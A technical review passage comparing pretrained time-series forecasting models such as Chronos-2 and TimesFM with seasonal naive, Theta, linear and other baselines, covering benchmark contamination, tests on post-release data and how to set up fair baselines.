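The best model also changes from task to task. Among 14 models, Chronos-2 came first on some tasks and last on at least one. Its average lead over a close rival does not reliably predict which of them will do better on a particular dataset.

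These comparisons are uncertain by a few percent, much less than the 30% lead over the seasonal naive forecast. Even basic networks beat that baseline after the same kind of training. Wen and colleagues replaced their transformer with three other designs of about 30 to 37 million parameters. The least accurate, a convolutional network, had a relative MASE of 0.791 on GIFT-Eval, compared with 0.731 for a transformer of similar size. Attention is therefore not necessary for a skill score of 21% on this benchmark.

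### Where the lead shrinks or disappears

The first pretrained models lost to the seasonal naive forecast on some kinds of data even when they beat it overall. These are some of the relative CRPS values that Aksu and colleagues reported in 2024, where a value above 1 is worse than the baseline:

| Group of tasks | TimesFM | Chronos, base | Moirai, base | VisionTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
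| Transport | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Web and cloud services | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Economics and finance | 0.73 | 0.77 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Healthcare | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Monthly data | 0.74 | 0.86 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Quarterly data | 0.85 | 0.84 | 1.13 | 1.05 |

The base version of Moirai was 50% worse than the baseline on monthly data, but the large version was 8% better. Pretraining therefore does not in itself prevent a model from beating the baseline.

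The models did worse on percentage error, which scores only the central forecast. On web and cloud data, TimesFM's percentage error was 2.37 times the baseline's, and Chronos (base)'s was 1.30 times. TimesFM also got worse relative to the baseline at longer horizons, with 0.93 times its percentage error at short horizons and 1.80 times at long ones. Aksu and colleagues attribute this to the two models' use of their own forecasts as inputs. Chronos-2 avoids most of this problem because it can forecast more than 1,000 steps at once.

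These group averages make the pretrained models look worse than the current leaderboard would. The leaderboard uses a geometric mean, but the 2024 domain and horizon figures agree with each other only if they are arithmetic means, which favour the baseline. Percentage errors also become very large when actual values are near zero, as can happen with cloud data. A few bad tasks may therefore account for much of TimesFM's 2.37.

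By 2026, the weak groups had mostly gone. Wen and colleagues give results by frequency and horizon for one version of their model:

| Group | Tasks | Relative MASE | Relative CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 seconds | 6 | 0.705 | 0.546 |
| Every 5 to 15 minutes | 30 | 0.723 | 0.489 |
| Hourly | 31 | 0.696 | 0.432 |
| Daily | 15 | 0.660 | 0.411 |
| Weekly | 8 | 0.773 | 0.621 |
| Monthly, quarterly and yearly | 7 | 0.906 | 0.809 |
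| Short horizon | 55 | 0.699 | 0.509 |
| Medium horizon | 21 | 0.735 | 0.467 |
| Long horizon | 21 | 0.756 | 0.455 |

The model beats the seasonal naive forecast in every group. Its lead in MASE is smallest, at 9%, on monthly and less frequent data, but Wen and colleagues warn that two of the seven tasks dominate that figure.

Other evidence suggests that pretrained models have the most difficulty gaining an advantage on infrequent data. Ansari and colleagues advise users with short histories of monthly or less frequent data to compare Chronos-2 with statistical methods, which may be as good. They also found that its forecasts get worse with fewer than about ten past values. On 110 categories of German consumer prices, Chronos-2 was about as accurate as Auto-ARIMA and similar methods when it forecast each category alone. It was more accurate only when it forecast related categories together.

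On Chronos-Bench-II, Chronos-2's error was 26.5% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's, but only about 9% lower than that of an average of several statistical forecasts, which had a skill score of 19.6%. The choice of baseline therefore greatly affects how useful pretraining appears on these short series.

A model that beats the seasonal naive forecast on average can still do worse on some tasks. Chronos-2's relative MASE has a standard deviation of 0.18 over the 97 GIFT-Eval tasks. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution around an average of 0.72, about six tasks would score above 1, which is worse than the seasonal naive forecast. This is only an estimate, but it gives a user with a new dataset reason to try the seasonal naive forecast too.

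### Linear models as a higher bar

Beating the seasonal naive forecast doesn't show that a large network is necessary, so several researchers have tested linear models against pretrained ones.

*Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, reports that a tuned linear regression beat iTransformer on GIFT-Eval and also beat Chronos Base, a popular pretrained model. The paper concludes that benchmarks need stronger baselines and more datasets with nonlinear patterns.

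Chronos Base is much easier to beat than Chronos-2. In the 2024 results, Chronos Base had an average relative CRPS of about 0.64, compared with about 0.63 for iTransformer and 0.56 for PatchTST. Chronos-2's quantile loss is now about 17% lower than PatchTST's. To match Chronos-2, the linear regression would have to beat Chronos Base by roughly a quarter. That seems unlikely, though only a direct comparison could settle it.

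Unlike Chronos Base, the linear regression needs training data from each target dataset, so its result shows only that someone with enough past data might not have needed Chronos Base.

*Are Time Series Foundation Models Ready for Zero-Shot Forecasting?*, an ICML workshop paper from the same year, proposes a model that is partly general and partly fitted to the target. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of contexts. The model, PCA+Linear, describes each context by how strongly it contains each pattern, then uses a linear layer to turn those few numbers into a forecast:

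ŷ = BPx + b

Here x is the context, P holds the patterns and B holds the weights of the linear layer. The method of extracting patterns is the same for every dataset, but B has to be trained on each one. Since BP is a matrix, the forecaster is a linear model with W restricted to the form BP. With a context of 512 steps, a horizon of 96 and 32 patterns, B has 3,072 weights, compared with 49,152 for an unrestricted W. The restriction limits overfitting in much the same way as the reduced-rank regression described earlier.

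The paper reports that PCA+Linear is competitive with the leading pretrained models of its time. PCA+Linear trains its last layer on the target, so this is evidence that zero-shot forecasting isn't needed when training data are available. The comparison doesn't cover TimesFM-3 or ci-proto, which came out a year or more later.

*Super-Linear* (2025) removes the need for target training. It is a small pretrained model with 2.5 million parameters that combines several linear forecasters, known as experts. In a mixture of this kind, the combination depends on the context:

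ŷ = g₁(x)W₁x + g₂(x)W₂x + …

Each W is a fixed matrix, and the numbers g₁, g₂ and so on set how much each expert contributes. Each expert is linear, but the mixture isn't, because these numbers can change with the context. The mixture could use one expert for a daily cycle and another for a weekly one, which a single W cannot do.

On GIFT-Eval, Super-Linear's MASE was 16% lower than that of TTM, the next smallest model in the comparison. If that was the TTM-R2 version in Ansari and colleagues' results, Super-Linear's relative MASE is about 0.86, a skill score of 14%. Chronos-2, which has 48 times as many parameters, would then have an error almost a fifth lower than Super-Linear's. The newest models are therefore almost certainly more accurate than Super-Linear, but its mixture of linear forecasts beat the seasonal naive forecast without training on the target data.

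*Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu et al., 2024), an earlier challenge to pretrained models, included a zero-shot autoregression. An autoregression with few weights can learn them from the context alone. For example, 500 hours of context with 24 past values as inputs give 476 examples for estimating 24 weights. The autoregression has the same information about the target as a pretrained model, so it is a closer match for a zero-shot test than ridge regression fitted to a long history.

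### How much could contamination explain?

Pretrained models were trained on so many public datasets that unseen test data are hard to find. Meyer and colleagues (2025) examined 401 datasets and 22 models and found that only 6% of the datasets, or about 24, had not been used to train any of the models.

GIFT-Eval's test data also overlap with the training data of TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, as Aksu and colleagues acknowledge. They offer a separate training collection of about 230 billion values without such overlap, but not every developer restricts training to it. According to Wen and colleagues, Moirai 2.0 was also trained on GIFT-Eval's training split, which contains the earlier part of the same series that the benchmark uses for testing. Chronos-2's training data include 48,000 monthly series from M4, the same number as in GIFT-Eval. This doesn't prove that Chronos-2 was trained on the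 values it had to forecast, since its developers may have left out the end of each series.

A training collection that doesn't overlap with one benchmark may still overlap with another. For example, ci-proto uses part of GIFT-Eval's training collection, with the data that overlapped with fev-bench removed.

Contamination helps pretrained models because their weights can retain information about the test period. A model may have trained on the exact values it has to forecast, or on closely related ones. If a heat wave raised electricity demand in two neighbouring regions, training on data from one could help the model forecast demand in the other.

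The seasonal naive forecast can't benefit from contamination, because it has no trained weights and only copies values from the context. Ridge regression can't either if the tester fits it only to data from before each forecast. Contamination therefore lowers only the pretrained model's error. If a model's true relative score is 0.80 and contamination cuts its error by 10%, its skill score rises from 20% to 28%.

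Wen and colleagues measured this effect by training two versions of their model. The first used only data with no known overlap with the benchmark, while the second used more data, including artificial mixtures of series from datasets that appear in 23 of the 97 tasks. The second version's relative MASE was 0.696, about 2% lower than the first version's 0.712. On the 74 tasks without overlap, the gap in MASE was smaller, and the first version had a slightly better CRPS.

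Some of the 2% may come from more varied training data rather than from exposure to the test datasets. On TIME, which was in neither version's training data, the second version's error was still 1.4% lower. The mixtures may also have hidden much of the original series, so training directly on the test data could have had a larger effect.

Overlap in a minority of tasks is also unlikely to explain the whole 30% lead. If a model only matched the seasonal naive forecast on 74 tasks, its error on the other 23 would have to be 78% lower than the baseline's to produce the same skill score.

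Most of Chronos-2's lead over the seasonal naive forecast on GIFT-Eval doesn't depend on contaminated data. The strongest evidence for this comes from a version that Ansari and colleagues trained only on artificial series, which could not have memorised any real test series. It had a skill score of 25.9% by MASE, compared with 28.1% for a version with the same training schedule that also used real data. The developers may still have chosen the first version's design partly because it did well on these benchmarks.

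Contamination is a bigger problem for ranking the pretrained models against each other than for comparing them with the baseline. A 2% advantage from contamination is small next to a 30% lead over the baseline, but it is larger than the 1% gap in MASE between Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5.

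## How do they compare on data the models have not seen?

On most data recorded after their release, the best pretrained models still have errors about 20% to 35% lower than the seasonal naive forecast. They improve on it by almost nothing for exchange rates, and on stock returns they do worse than a forecast of zero. Most of the simple methods that still beat them suit the data better than repeating the last cycle does.

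### Thirteen forecasters on 1 January 2026

Meyer and colleagues found very few public datasets that no model had trained on, so the cleanest test data are those recorded after a model's release. In September 2026, Moghadasi and Ghaderi built such a test from data that public institutions publish continuously, with all forecasts starting on 1 January 2026. They compared four classical methods, three models trained on each dataset and six pretrained models. The table gives mean MASE for some of them. Theta is a classical method, and N-BEATS is a neural network trained on each dataset.

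| Data | Series | Steps ahead | Seasonal naive | Theta | N-BEATS | Best pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia views, daily | 500 | 14 | 1.080 | 0.961 | 0.870 | 0.689 (TimesFM-3) |
| Wikipedia views, weekly | 500 | 13 | 1.642 | 1.499 | 1.326 | 1.073 (TimesFM-3) |
| Wikipedia views, monthly | 500 | 8 | 0.822 | 0.746 | 0.819 | 0.620 (Chronos-2) |
| Weather, hourly | 300 | 48 | 1.359 | 1.280 | 1.093 | 1.043 (Chronos-2) |
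| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 48 | 1.142 | 1.120 | 0.903 | 0.895 (Chronos-2) |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 46 | 48 | 1.443 | 1.045 | 1.227 | 1.155 (Chronos-2) |
| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 14 | 2.405 | 2.448 | 2.539 | 2.390 (Chronos-2) |

On daily Wikipedia views, TimesFM-3's error was 36% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's. The gap was almost as large on weekly views, but the baseline there used a seasonal period of m = 1, so it repeated the last value.

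Moghadasi and Ghaderi compare the methods by average rank and count a win only where the Friedman test finds significant differences. By this standard, pretrained models win five of the seven groups. On air quality, however, N-BEATS is within 1% of the best pretrained model, so pretraining there mainly saves the work of training a network.

On exchange rates, the test found no reliable difference between any of the 13 methods, as expected for series close to random walks. This is weak evidence because all 29 currencies are priced against the euro over the same 14 days, so a general move in the euro affects every series at once. The baseline was also weak for such data, since repeating the last value would have an expected error about 18% lower on a pure random walk.

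Theta ranked first on Danish electricity, although the leading pretrained models were statistically tied with it. All six pretrained models beat the seasonal naive forecast. The result covers only 1 and 2 January, and 1 January is a public holiday. The seasonal naive forecast repeated New Year's Eve for both days. Moghadasi and Ghaderi interpret the electricity result as no evidence that pretrained models are better, but not as proof that they are worse.

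### How Theta works

Theta dates from 2000 and won the M3 forecasting competition. It first removes the seasonal pattern, usually by dividing each value by the typical ratio for its position in the cycle. It then fits a straight line to the adjusted series y by least squares and makes a second series, Z, in which every deviation from the line is twice as large:

```
line(t) = a + b·t
Z(t)    = line(t) + 2·(y(t) − line(t))
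```

The average of the line and Z is the adjusted series itself. Theta forecasts the two separately, averages the forecasts and restores the seasonal pattern. It extends the line as it is. For Z it uses simple exponential smoothing, which keeps a running level

ℓ(t) = α·Z(t) + (1 − α)·ℓ(t−1)

and forecasts the latest level at every future step. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old values lose their influence.

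For example, if the adjusted series is 10, 12, 11, 15, 17, the fitted line rises by 1.7 per step and reaches 18.1 at the next step. Z is 10.4, 12.7, 9.0, 15.3, 17.6. With α = 0.5 and a starting level of 10.4, the smoothed level ends at 15.2, so Theta forecasts the average of 18.1 and 15.2, which is about 16.6.

For a long series, the whole procedure is nearly the same as smoothing y directly and adding a trend with half the slope of the line:

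ŷ(t+h) = ℓ + (b/2)·(h − 1 + 1/α), where ℓ is now the smoothed level of y

This may explain why Theta did well on electricity. It averages the daily pattern over up to 12 weeks, so it copies much less noise than the seasonal naive forecast, and it takes the current level from the most recent values.

Theta is a weighted sum of past values, apart from the seasonal adjustment and the choice of α, so a ridge regression with a long enough context might have done well on the same data. Moghadasi and Ghaderi didn't include one. The nearest equivalent is again Auto-ARIMA, which beat the seasonal naive forecast in five of the seven groups. Its MASE of 1.183 on electricity is within the pretrained models' range of 1.155 to 1.279.

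Theta's prediction intervals were also more cautious. An 80% interval should contain the outcome 80% of the time. On electricity, Theta's intervals did so 86% of the time, compared with only 62% to 69% for the pretrained models. But TimesFM-3 had a slightly lower quantile loss than Theta (0.294 versus 0.298), so Theta led on electricity only in the central forecast.

### One model came out too late

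The test data are certain to be unseen only if every pretrained model came out before 1 January 2026. Moghadasi and Ghaderi state that all six did, but this appears to be wrong for TimesFM-3, which Google announced on 31 August 2026. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting*, from December 2025, lists TimesFM 2.5, released in September 2025, as the latest version. TimesFM-3 could therefore have trained on some of the test data, unless Google released it eight months before announcing it.

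The main results don't depend on TimesFM-3. Without it, the best MASE from a pretrained model is 0.695 on daily Wikipedia views and 1.089 on weekly views, both from TimesFM 2.5. The best figures for the other five groups come from Chronos-2, which dates from October 2025.

### Does familiarity with a domain survive a later test date?

Moghadasi and Ghaderi argue that testing a model on new data rules out memorisation, but the model may still be familiar with that kind of data. A model trained on years of Wikipedia traffic has learned its usual patterns, which still hold in 2026.

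Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that the best pretrained model's lead over the best classical method was largest on weekly Wikipedia views, at 28%. TimesFM's developers say Wikipedia views make up most of its training data, with about 100 billion values up to late 2023. Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for another explanation, but neither the strength of the seasonal pattern nor the irregularity of the series accounted for where the gains were larger or smaller.

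The six pretrained models were ranked against each other on every series to check whether Wikipedia traffic simply suits all of them. On Wikipedia, the two TimesFM models placed 0.53 ranks better on average than the three Chronos models, compared with only 0.09 on the other data. Because all the models forecast the same series, the difficulty of the series can't by itself explain the larger gap on Wikipedia.

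TimesFM-3's late release and the two older Chronos-Bolt models could each have caused part of the difference. But the pattern remains without those three models. In the published ranks, TimesFM 2.5 is ahead of Chronos-2 by about 0.3 ranks on Wikipedia and behind it by about 0.4 elsewhere.

The effect is small, however. In a random pairing of a Wikipedia series with another series, TimesFM's advantage is larger on the Wikipedia one only about 56% of the time. Chronos-2 also achieves most of TimesFM's gain on Wikipedia. Its error is 21% below the best classical method's on daily views, compared with 26% for TimesFM-3, and 26% below on weekly views, compared with 28%. On monthly views, Chronos-2 has the lowest error of any method. TimesFM's familiarity with Wikipedia traffic can therefore explain only a few percentage points of its gain, unless Chronos-2 also learned from a lot of similar traffic.

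The two families could also differ on Wikipedia for reasons unrelated to training data, such as how well they handle sudden bursts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their finding as an association and call for tests that exclude whole domains from training. A model's familiarity with the domain is an advantage for someone who wants to forecast web traffic, and is a problem only when a test is meant to show how the model will do in an unfamiliar domain.

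### A preregistered test on Nordic electricity

In *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, Nicolaysen (2026) fixed the design and the analysis code before making any forecasts with pretrained models, which prevents a researcher from picking the analysis with the most attractive result. The task was to forecast carbon intensity, the greenhouse gas emissions per kilowatt-hour of electricity, for each of the next 96 hours in nine price zones of Norway and Sweden.

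The pretrained models were Chronos-2 and two sizes of Timestral, which Mistral AI released on 15 October 2026. They received the last 8,192 hours of each series, or about 11 months. They were compared with SARIMA, which is ARIMA with a seasonal cycle, and a model built from decision trees (GBM), both reused unchanged from an earlier project. A seasonal naive forecast that copied the previous week was included as a reference but was not part of the formal tests.

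The first test used 361 daily starting points in 2025. The models may have trained on some of this period, so a second test used only 14 starting points from 16 October 2026, the day after Timestral's release. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error, averaged over the nine zones:

| Model | 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive, weekly | 9.1% | – |
| SARIMA | 7.6% | 9.3% |
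| GBM | 7.3% | 9.2% |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4% | 8.5% |
| Timestral, 5 million parameters | 6.3% | 8.4% |
| Timestral, 209 million parameters | 6.2% | 8.0% |

In 2025, the three pretrained models' errors were 30% to 32% lower than those from copying the value from a week earlier, and 15% to 18% lower than SARIMA's. All three models beat SARIMA in every zone. Copying the previous day's values might have been a harder baseline to beat, because week-old values miss recent changes in wind and water power.

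The 2026 differences are in the same direction, but Nicolaysen reports them as "not determined". Consecutive 96-hour forecasts share 72 hours, so the 14 starting points cover only about 17 days. Nicolaysen had calculated in advance that this sample could reliably detect only differences of about 3 percentage points, and the actual differences were 0.7 to 1.3 points. Four of the six comparisons had p-values below 0.05, but Nicolaysen followed the rule set beforehand.

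The rule may be too strict, because its threshold is based on how much the gap between SARIMA and GBM varied in 2025, and the gap between a pretrained model and a baseline may vary less. Some zones also had poor data. In one, carbon intensity stayed at exactly 24 grams throughout the 2026 test, and in another, more than half the hourly values were gap-filled. Even so, the models kept at least 70% of their 2025 advantage, measured in percentage points. If that advantage had come mainly from contamination, most of it should have disappeared.

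The pretrained models were also not overconfident here. Their 80% intervals contained the outcome 81% to 84% of the time, so pretrained models do not always produce the narrow ranges seen in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's test.

### Business processes

The business-process study uses daily counts of how often one step of a process directly follows another, for example in hospital billing. Its baseline repeats the previous week's counts. The underlying logs are public, but the daily counts differ a lot from the series that pretrained models usually train on.

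On hospital billing, all the pretrained models had errors 16% to 21% below the baseline's. On BPI2017, the dataset with the strongest seasonal pattern, TimesFM 2.5 and Moirai 2.0 had errors 17% below the baseline's, but the smallest version of Chronos-Bolt had an error 40% above it, and three other small or older models also did worse than the baseline. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Moirai 2.0 has only 11 million parameters, fewer than any of the models that did worse than the baseline except the smallest Chronos-Bolt.

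Forecasts with lower errors were not always more useful. The researchers also combined the forecast counts into a map of the whole process and checked how many actual cases fitted it. On the sepsis data, 39% of cases fitted the map from the seasonal naive forecast, but only 4% to 18% fitted the maps from the three best pretrained models. Most steps in this data are rare, so the typical daily count is zero. Forecasting zero gives a low absolute error but removes the step from the map, whereas the seasonal naive forecast copies last week's counts and so keeps the steps that occurred then.

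### Stock returns

Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, forecast next-day returns on US shares from 2001 to 2023. They report R², a skill score that compares a model's squared errors with those from always forecasting a return of zero. Forecasting a return of zero is roughly the same as repeating the last price.

None of the main models scored above zero. CatBoost, a tree-based method, came closest, with a score of −0.03% when given 512 days of past returns. The largest Chronos model scored −1.37% zero-shot, and TimesFM 2 scored −2.80%. With only five days of returns, they scored −47% and −28% respectively. Fine-tuning lowered TimesFM 2's score to −147%, even with the longest context. Some of these models may have trained on data from the test period, but that would have helped them, so it can't explain the poor scores. Regularised linear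 models, which included ridge regression, generally did worse than the tree-based methods.

A model can have larger errors than a constant forecast of zero and still rank shares usefully. Rahimikia and colleagues simulated buying the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts each day and selling short the tenth with the lowest. Toto's R² was −111%, meaning its squared error was more than twice that of forecasting zero. Yet its portfolio had a Sharpe ratio, or return relative to risk, of 6.10, close to CatBoost's 6.39. These ratios ignore trading costs. At a cost of 0.4% per trade, every strategy in the study's cost tables had a negative Sharpe ratio.

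### One household's electricity

Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested models on two years of daily electricity use from a single home, which no pretrained model had seen. They fine-tuned TimesFM, which has about 500 million parameters, and trained SAMformer, a network with fewer than 50,000, from scratch. When forecasting 128 days from the previous 128, SAMformer had a lower mean absolute error (4.28) than TimesFM (4.49).

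Karaouli and colleagues take this as evidence that small dedicated models can beat large pretrained ones. But their zero-shot results include 3.78 for TiRex with the same context and horizon. If the test windows were also the same, TiRex, a pretrained model, beat both without any training on this home. The study has no naive or linear baseline, so it doesn't show whether any of these forecasts was better than copying last week's values.

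### Noisy periodic signals

A linear model did best in a test on artificial data. Datta Gupta (2025), in *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models on Noisy Periodic Time Series*, added up between one and 20 sine waves, mixed in random noise and asked each model to forecast 64 steps from 512. In set A, the waves fit together into a fairly short repeating pattern. In set B, their frequencies are unrelated, so the full pattern usually takes far longer than the context to repeat. The mean squared errors were:

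| Model | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear autoregression | 10.83 | 13.32 |
| Chronos, base | 11.62 | 35.02 |
| TimesFM | 23.60 | 33.32 |
| Lag-Llama | 30.17 | 42.75 |
| Moirai, base | 30.33 | 42.31 |

The characteristic roots described earlier explain the result on set B. Each sine wave adds one pair of roots, so a sum of 20 noiseless waves follows an exact linear rule with 40 weights, however long the full pattern takes to repeat. The autoregression can estimate this rule from 512 values. A seasonal naive forecast, which Datta Gupta didn't test, would have had no complete cycle to copy.

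The test suits linear models by construction, and it includes only early pretrained models. When the samples were close together, the autoregression overfitted and Chronos beat it on set A. The autoregression had no penalty on its weights, so ridge regression, which adds one, could reduce this overfitting.

### Copying what followed the closest match

Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, test a method that doesn't need to be given the cycle length, because it finds a stretch to copy by itself:

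1. Take the last D values of the context.
2. Compare them with every earlier run of D values, leaving out the most recent ones.
3. Find the run with the smallest distance, meaning the square root of the summed squared differences. Call its last position s.
4. Copy everything from position s + 1 to the end of the context, and repeat it if the horizon is longer.

In the small series used earlier, 10, 20, 30, 20, 12, 22, 30, 18, with D = 2, the last two values are 30 and 18, and the closest earlier pair is 30 and 20, at positions 3 and 4. The forecast repeats the values that followed that pair, 12, 22, 30, 18, which is also the seasonal naive forecast with m = 4. In general, context parroting is a seasonal naive forecast with m = L − s, except that m depends on the match and can change from one forecast to the next.

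Zhang and Gilpin tested parroting on simulations of 135 chaotic systems, in which small differences between two starting states grow exponentially. With 512 values of context, parroting had a lower error than Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM 2.0, Time-MoE, Moirai 2.0 and DynaMix, a model pretrained specifically on chaotic systems. It needed about a millionth of Chronos's computation. Copying an earlier stretch of the series works because a system that returns close to an earlier state follows nearly the same path for a while. Several of the pretrained models forecast swings that were too small and soon settled at the average.

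Longer contexts contain closer matches, so the one-step error shrinks roughly in proportion to L^(−1/d), where L is the context length and d is the dimension of the set of states the system visits. With d = 2, four times as much context halves the error. Chronos did better than parroting with short contexts, partly because it can continue a local trend.

Results on four other kinds of data were closer. These are mean absolute errors over 50 steps:

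| Data | Parroting | Chronos | TimesFM 2.0 | Moirai 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent flow (simulated) | 0.403 | 0.431 | 0.510 | 0.382 |
| Heart recordings | 0.624 | 0.873 | 0.723 | 0.684 |
| Electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.196 | 0.213 |
| Coupled oscillators (simulated) | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.624 | 0.004 |

Moirai 2.0 did better on turbulence and tied on the oscillators. It also had the lower squared error on heart recordings, where copying a heartbeat causes large errors if the copy is slightly early or late.

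Many of these series are free of noise, which favours copying a single stretch. On noisy data, parroting would copy old noise just as the seasonal naive forecast does. Parroting assumes that the system's behaviour doesn't change over time. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that a version of parroting adapted to changing series could replace the seasonal naive forecast as a general baseline.

### Forecasts filed before the outcome exists

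Any fixed test set can end up in the training data of a later model. Live benchmarks avoid this by collecting forecasts before the outcomes occur.

*TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform that tests forecasts of electricity demand, generation and prices against values that do not exist yet. It covers 186 series in 14 challenges. At a fixed time each day, the platform releases the latest 1,000 values of each series in a challenge. Forecasts are due before the next value appears, 15 minutes or an hour later depending on the data. The horizon is one day for 15-minute data and three days for hourly data.

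The platform then computes each model's mean MASE for the round and compares every pair of models. The model with the lower MASE wins, and the results feed into an Elo rating, the system used for chess players. Because Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches, the platform replays the rounds 500 times in random order to estimate the uncertainty. A new model gets a rank only after four weeks of results, according to TS-Arena.

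The live-testing platform runs the seasonal naive forecast and three other simple rules alongside the pretrained models, which use their developers' recommended settings. In the first year, established pretrained models earned stable ratings, and some newcomers were competitive immediately. Models can still be familiar with the kind of data used in live tests, though, since energy data are common in training collections.

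Garza, Rosillo and colleagues (2026), in *Impermanent*, use activity on the software platform GitHub. They count new issues, code contributions and stars for 400 popular projects by the hour, day, week and month. Unlike most benchmarks, theirs divides each model's score by that of a forecast of zero at every step. These were some of the standings on 12 February 2026, with lower values better throughout:

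| Model | Median scaled MASE | Average rank, MASE | Average rank, CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.609 | 2.98 | 2.04 |
| TiRex | 0.757 | 2.94 | 4.22 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.786 | 3.03 | 4.17 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.789 | 3.34 | 4.35 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.272 | 5.39 | 9.50 |
| Theta, optimised version | 1.522 | 5.84 | 6.09 |
| Auto-ARIMA | 3.157 | 7.84 | 5.84 |

The seasonal naive forecast came fifth of the 11 ranked methods on MASE, behind the four pretrained models and ahead of every statistical method. Its median MASE of 1.272 means its error was typically higher than that of forecasting no activity. It came last on CRPS.

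These standings are early, as the hourly results began only on 8 February. The forecasts cannot all have been live, because the monthly series start on 1 October 2025, nearly three weeks before Chronos-2 was released. Its first monthly forecast was probably made after that start date. Garza and colleagues expect the rankings to change as results accumulate.

### Where the pretrained models gain most

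Several of these studies include a naive forecast, so their results can be put on one scale. The table gives the best pretrained model's error divided by the naive forecast's:

| Data | Naive forecast | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia views, daily | Last week | 0.64 |
| Nordic carbon intensity, 2025 | Last week | 0.68 |
| Weather, hourly | Previous day | 0.77 |
| Hospital billing | Last week | 0.79 |
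| Danish electricity | Previous day | 0.80 |
| BPI2017 business process | Last week | 0.83 |
| Exchange rates | Seven steps earlier | 0.99 |
| US stock returns (squared error, best Chronos model) | Zero | 1.01 |

Where past values help to predict the future, current pretrained models beat seasonal naive forecasts by roughly 15% to 35%, similar to their lead on public benchmarks. Memorised test data therefore probably don't account for most of the benchmark results. The lead disappears on exchange rates and stock returns, where there is little to predict.

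The simple methods that beat pretrained models each rely on an assumption that was true of the data. Theta assumes a stable daily shape, the autoregression assumes a sum of waves, and parroting assumes a system that returns to earlier states. A user who knows that such an assumption holds may do better with the matching method, while a pretrained model has to infer the pattern from the context. Neither Moghadasi and Ghaderi nor Nicolaysen tested a well-tuned ridge regression, so it is still unknown how one would compare on data recorded after the models' release.

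## How should the baselines be set up for a fair comparison?

In a fair comparison, the tester chooses all baseline settings using data from before the test period, then scores every method on forecasts for the same times. The example here is day-ahead forecasting of Victoria's hourly demand, which has daily and weekly cycles.

Published comparisons often don't set up their baselines fairly. Hyndman reports Bergmeir's (2024) complaint, in *LLMs and Foundational Models*, that the statistical methods in papers on pretrained forecasters are often badly implemented, chosen selectively or missing. *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* also lists "reporting of suboptimal statistical models" among the field's flaws.

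### Splitting the data by date

Suppose the tester has hourly demand for 2021 to 2024. The first two years (17,520 hours) are for training, 2023 is for choosing settings, and 2024 is for the test. Forecasting the next 24 hours at each midnight in 2024 gives 366 test forecasts. Every method has to forecast the same 366 days. If a model fails on some days, the tester can drop those days for all methods or replace the missing forecasts with the seasonal naive forecast, but should report which.

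The data used to choose settings should come before the test data, as they would in real use. *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (2026) gives results for a university building over 566 days. TimesFM 3.0 had a mean absolute error of 16.60 kWh, 43% lower than the 29.16 kWh from copying the previous week. But its settings were chosen using a validation period later than those 566 days, so the paper calls the scores exploratory.

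### Choosing which cycle to copy

For hourly demand, the natural choices for the seasonal period m are 24 (one day) and 168 (one week). The tester should run both on 2023 data and use the better one as the main baseline for 2024, but report both. Choosing m on the 2024 data would make the baseline look slightly better than it could have been in practice.

The two can have similar average errors for different reasons, since the daily copy does badly on Saturdays and Mondays and the weekly copy misses recent changes in the weather. Suppose the daily copy misses by 700 MW on Saturdays and Mondays and by 300 MW on the other five days, and the weekly copy misses by 400 MW every day. A third rule uses the weekly copy on Saturdays and Mondays and the daily copy otherwise. A model with an error of 300 MW would get these skill scores:

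| Reference | Mean error | Model's skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Previous day | 414 MW | 28% |
| Previous week | 400 MW | 25% |
| Day or week, by weekday | 329 MW | 9% |

*How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models* (2026) studies this effect on hourly electricity load and uses validation data to choose between references. The choice affects the size and certainty of the models' gains, but not how the models rank.

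The copied values must also be available when the forecast is made. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) describes forecasts made at 2 p.m., when that day's data are still incomplete, so it uses a 48-hour lag. The general formula for the seasonal naive forecast instead uses the latest available value for each hour. To forecast all of tomorrow, it copies today's values for the hours up to 2 p.m. and yesterday's for the remaining ten. A pretrained model in the same test should also get no data from after 2 p.m.

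The last-value forecast belongs in the results too, because it shows whether the seasonal naive forecast is a weak reference. In *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), the last-value forecast's MASE was within 1% of the seasonal naive forecast's at every horizon, so a skill score against either would have been almost the same on that data.

### Short, intermittent and gappy series

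If a series has fewer than m values, the tester can copy a shorter cycle or the last value. Leaving the baseline out would let the pretrained model win by default.

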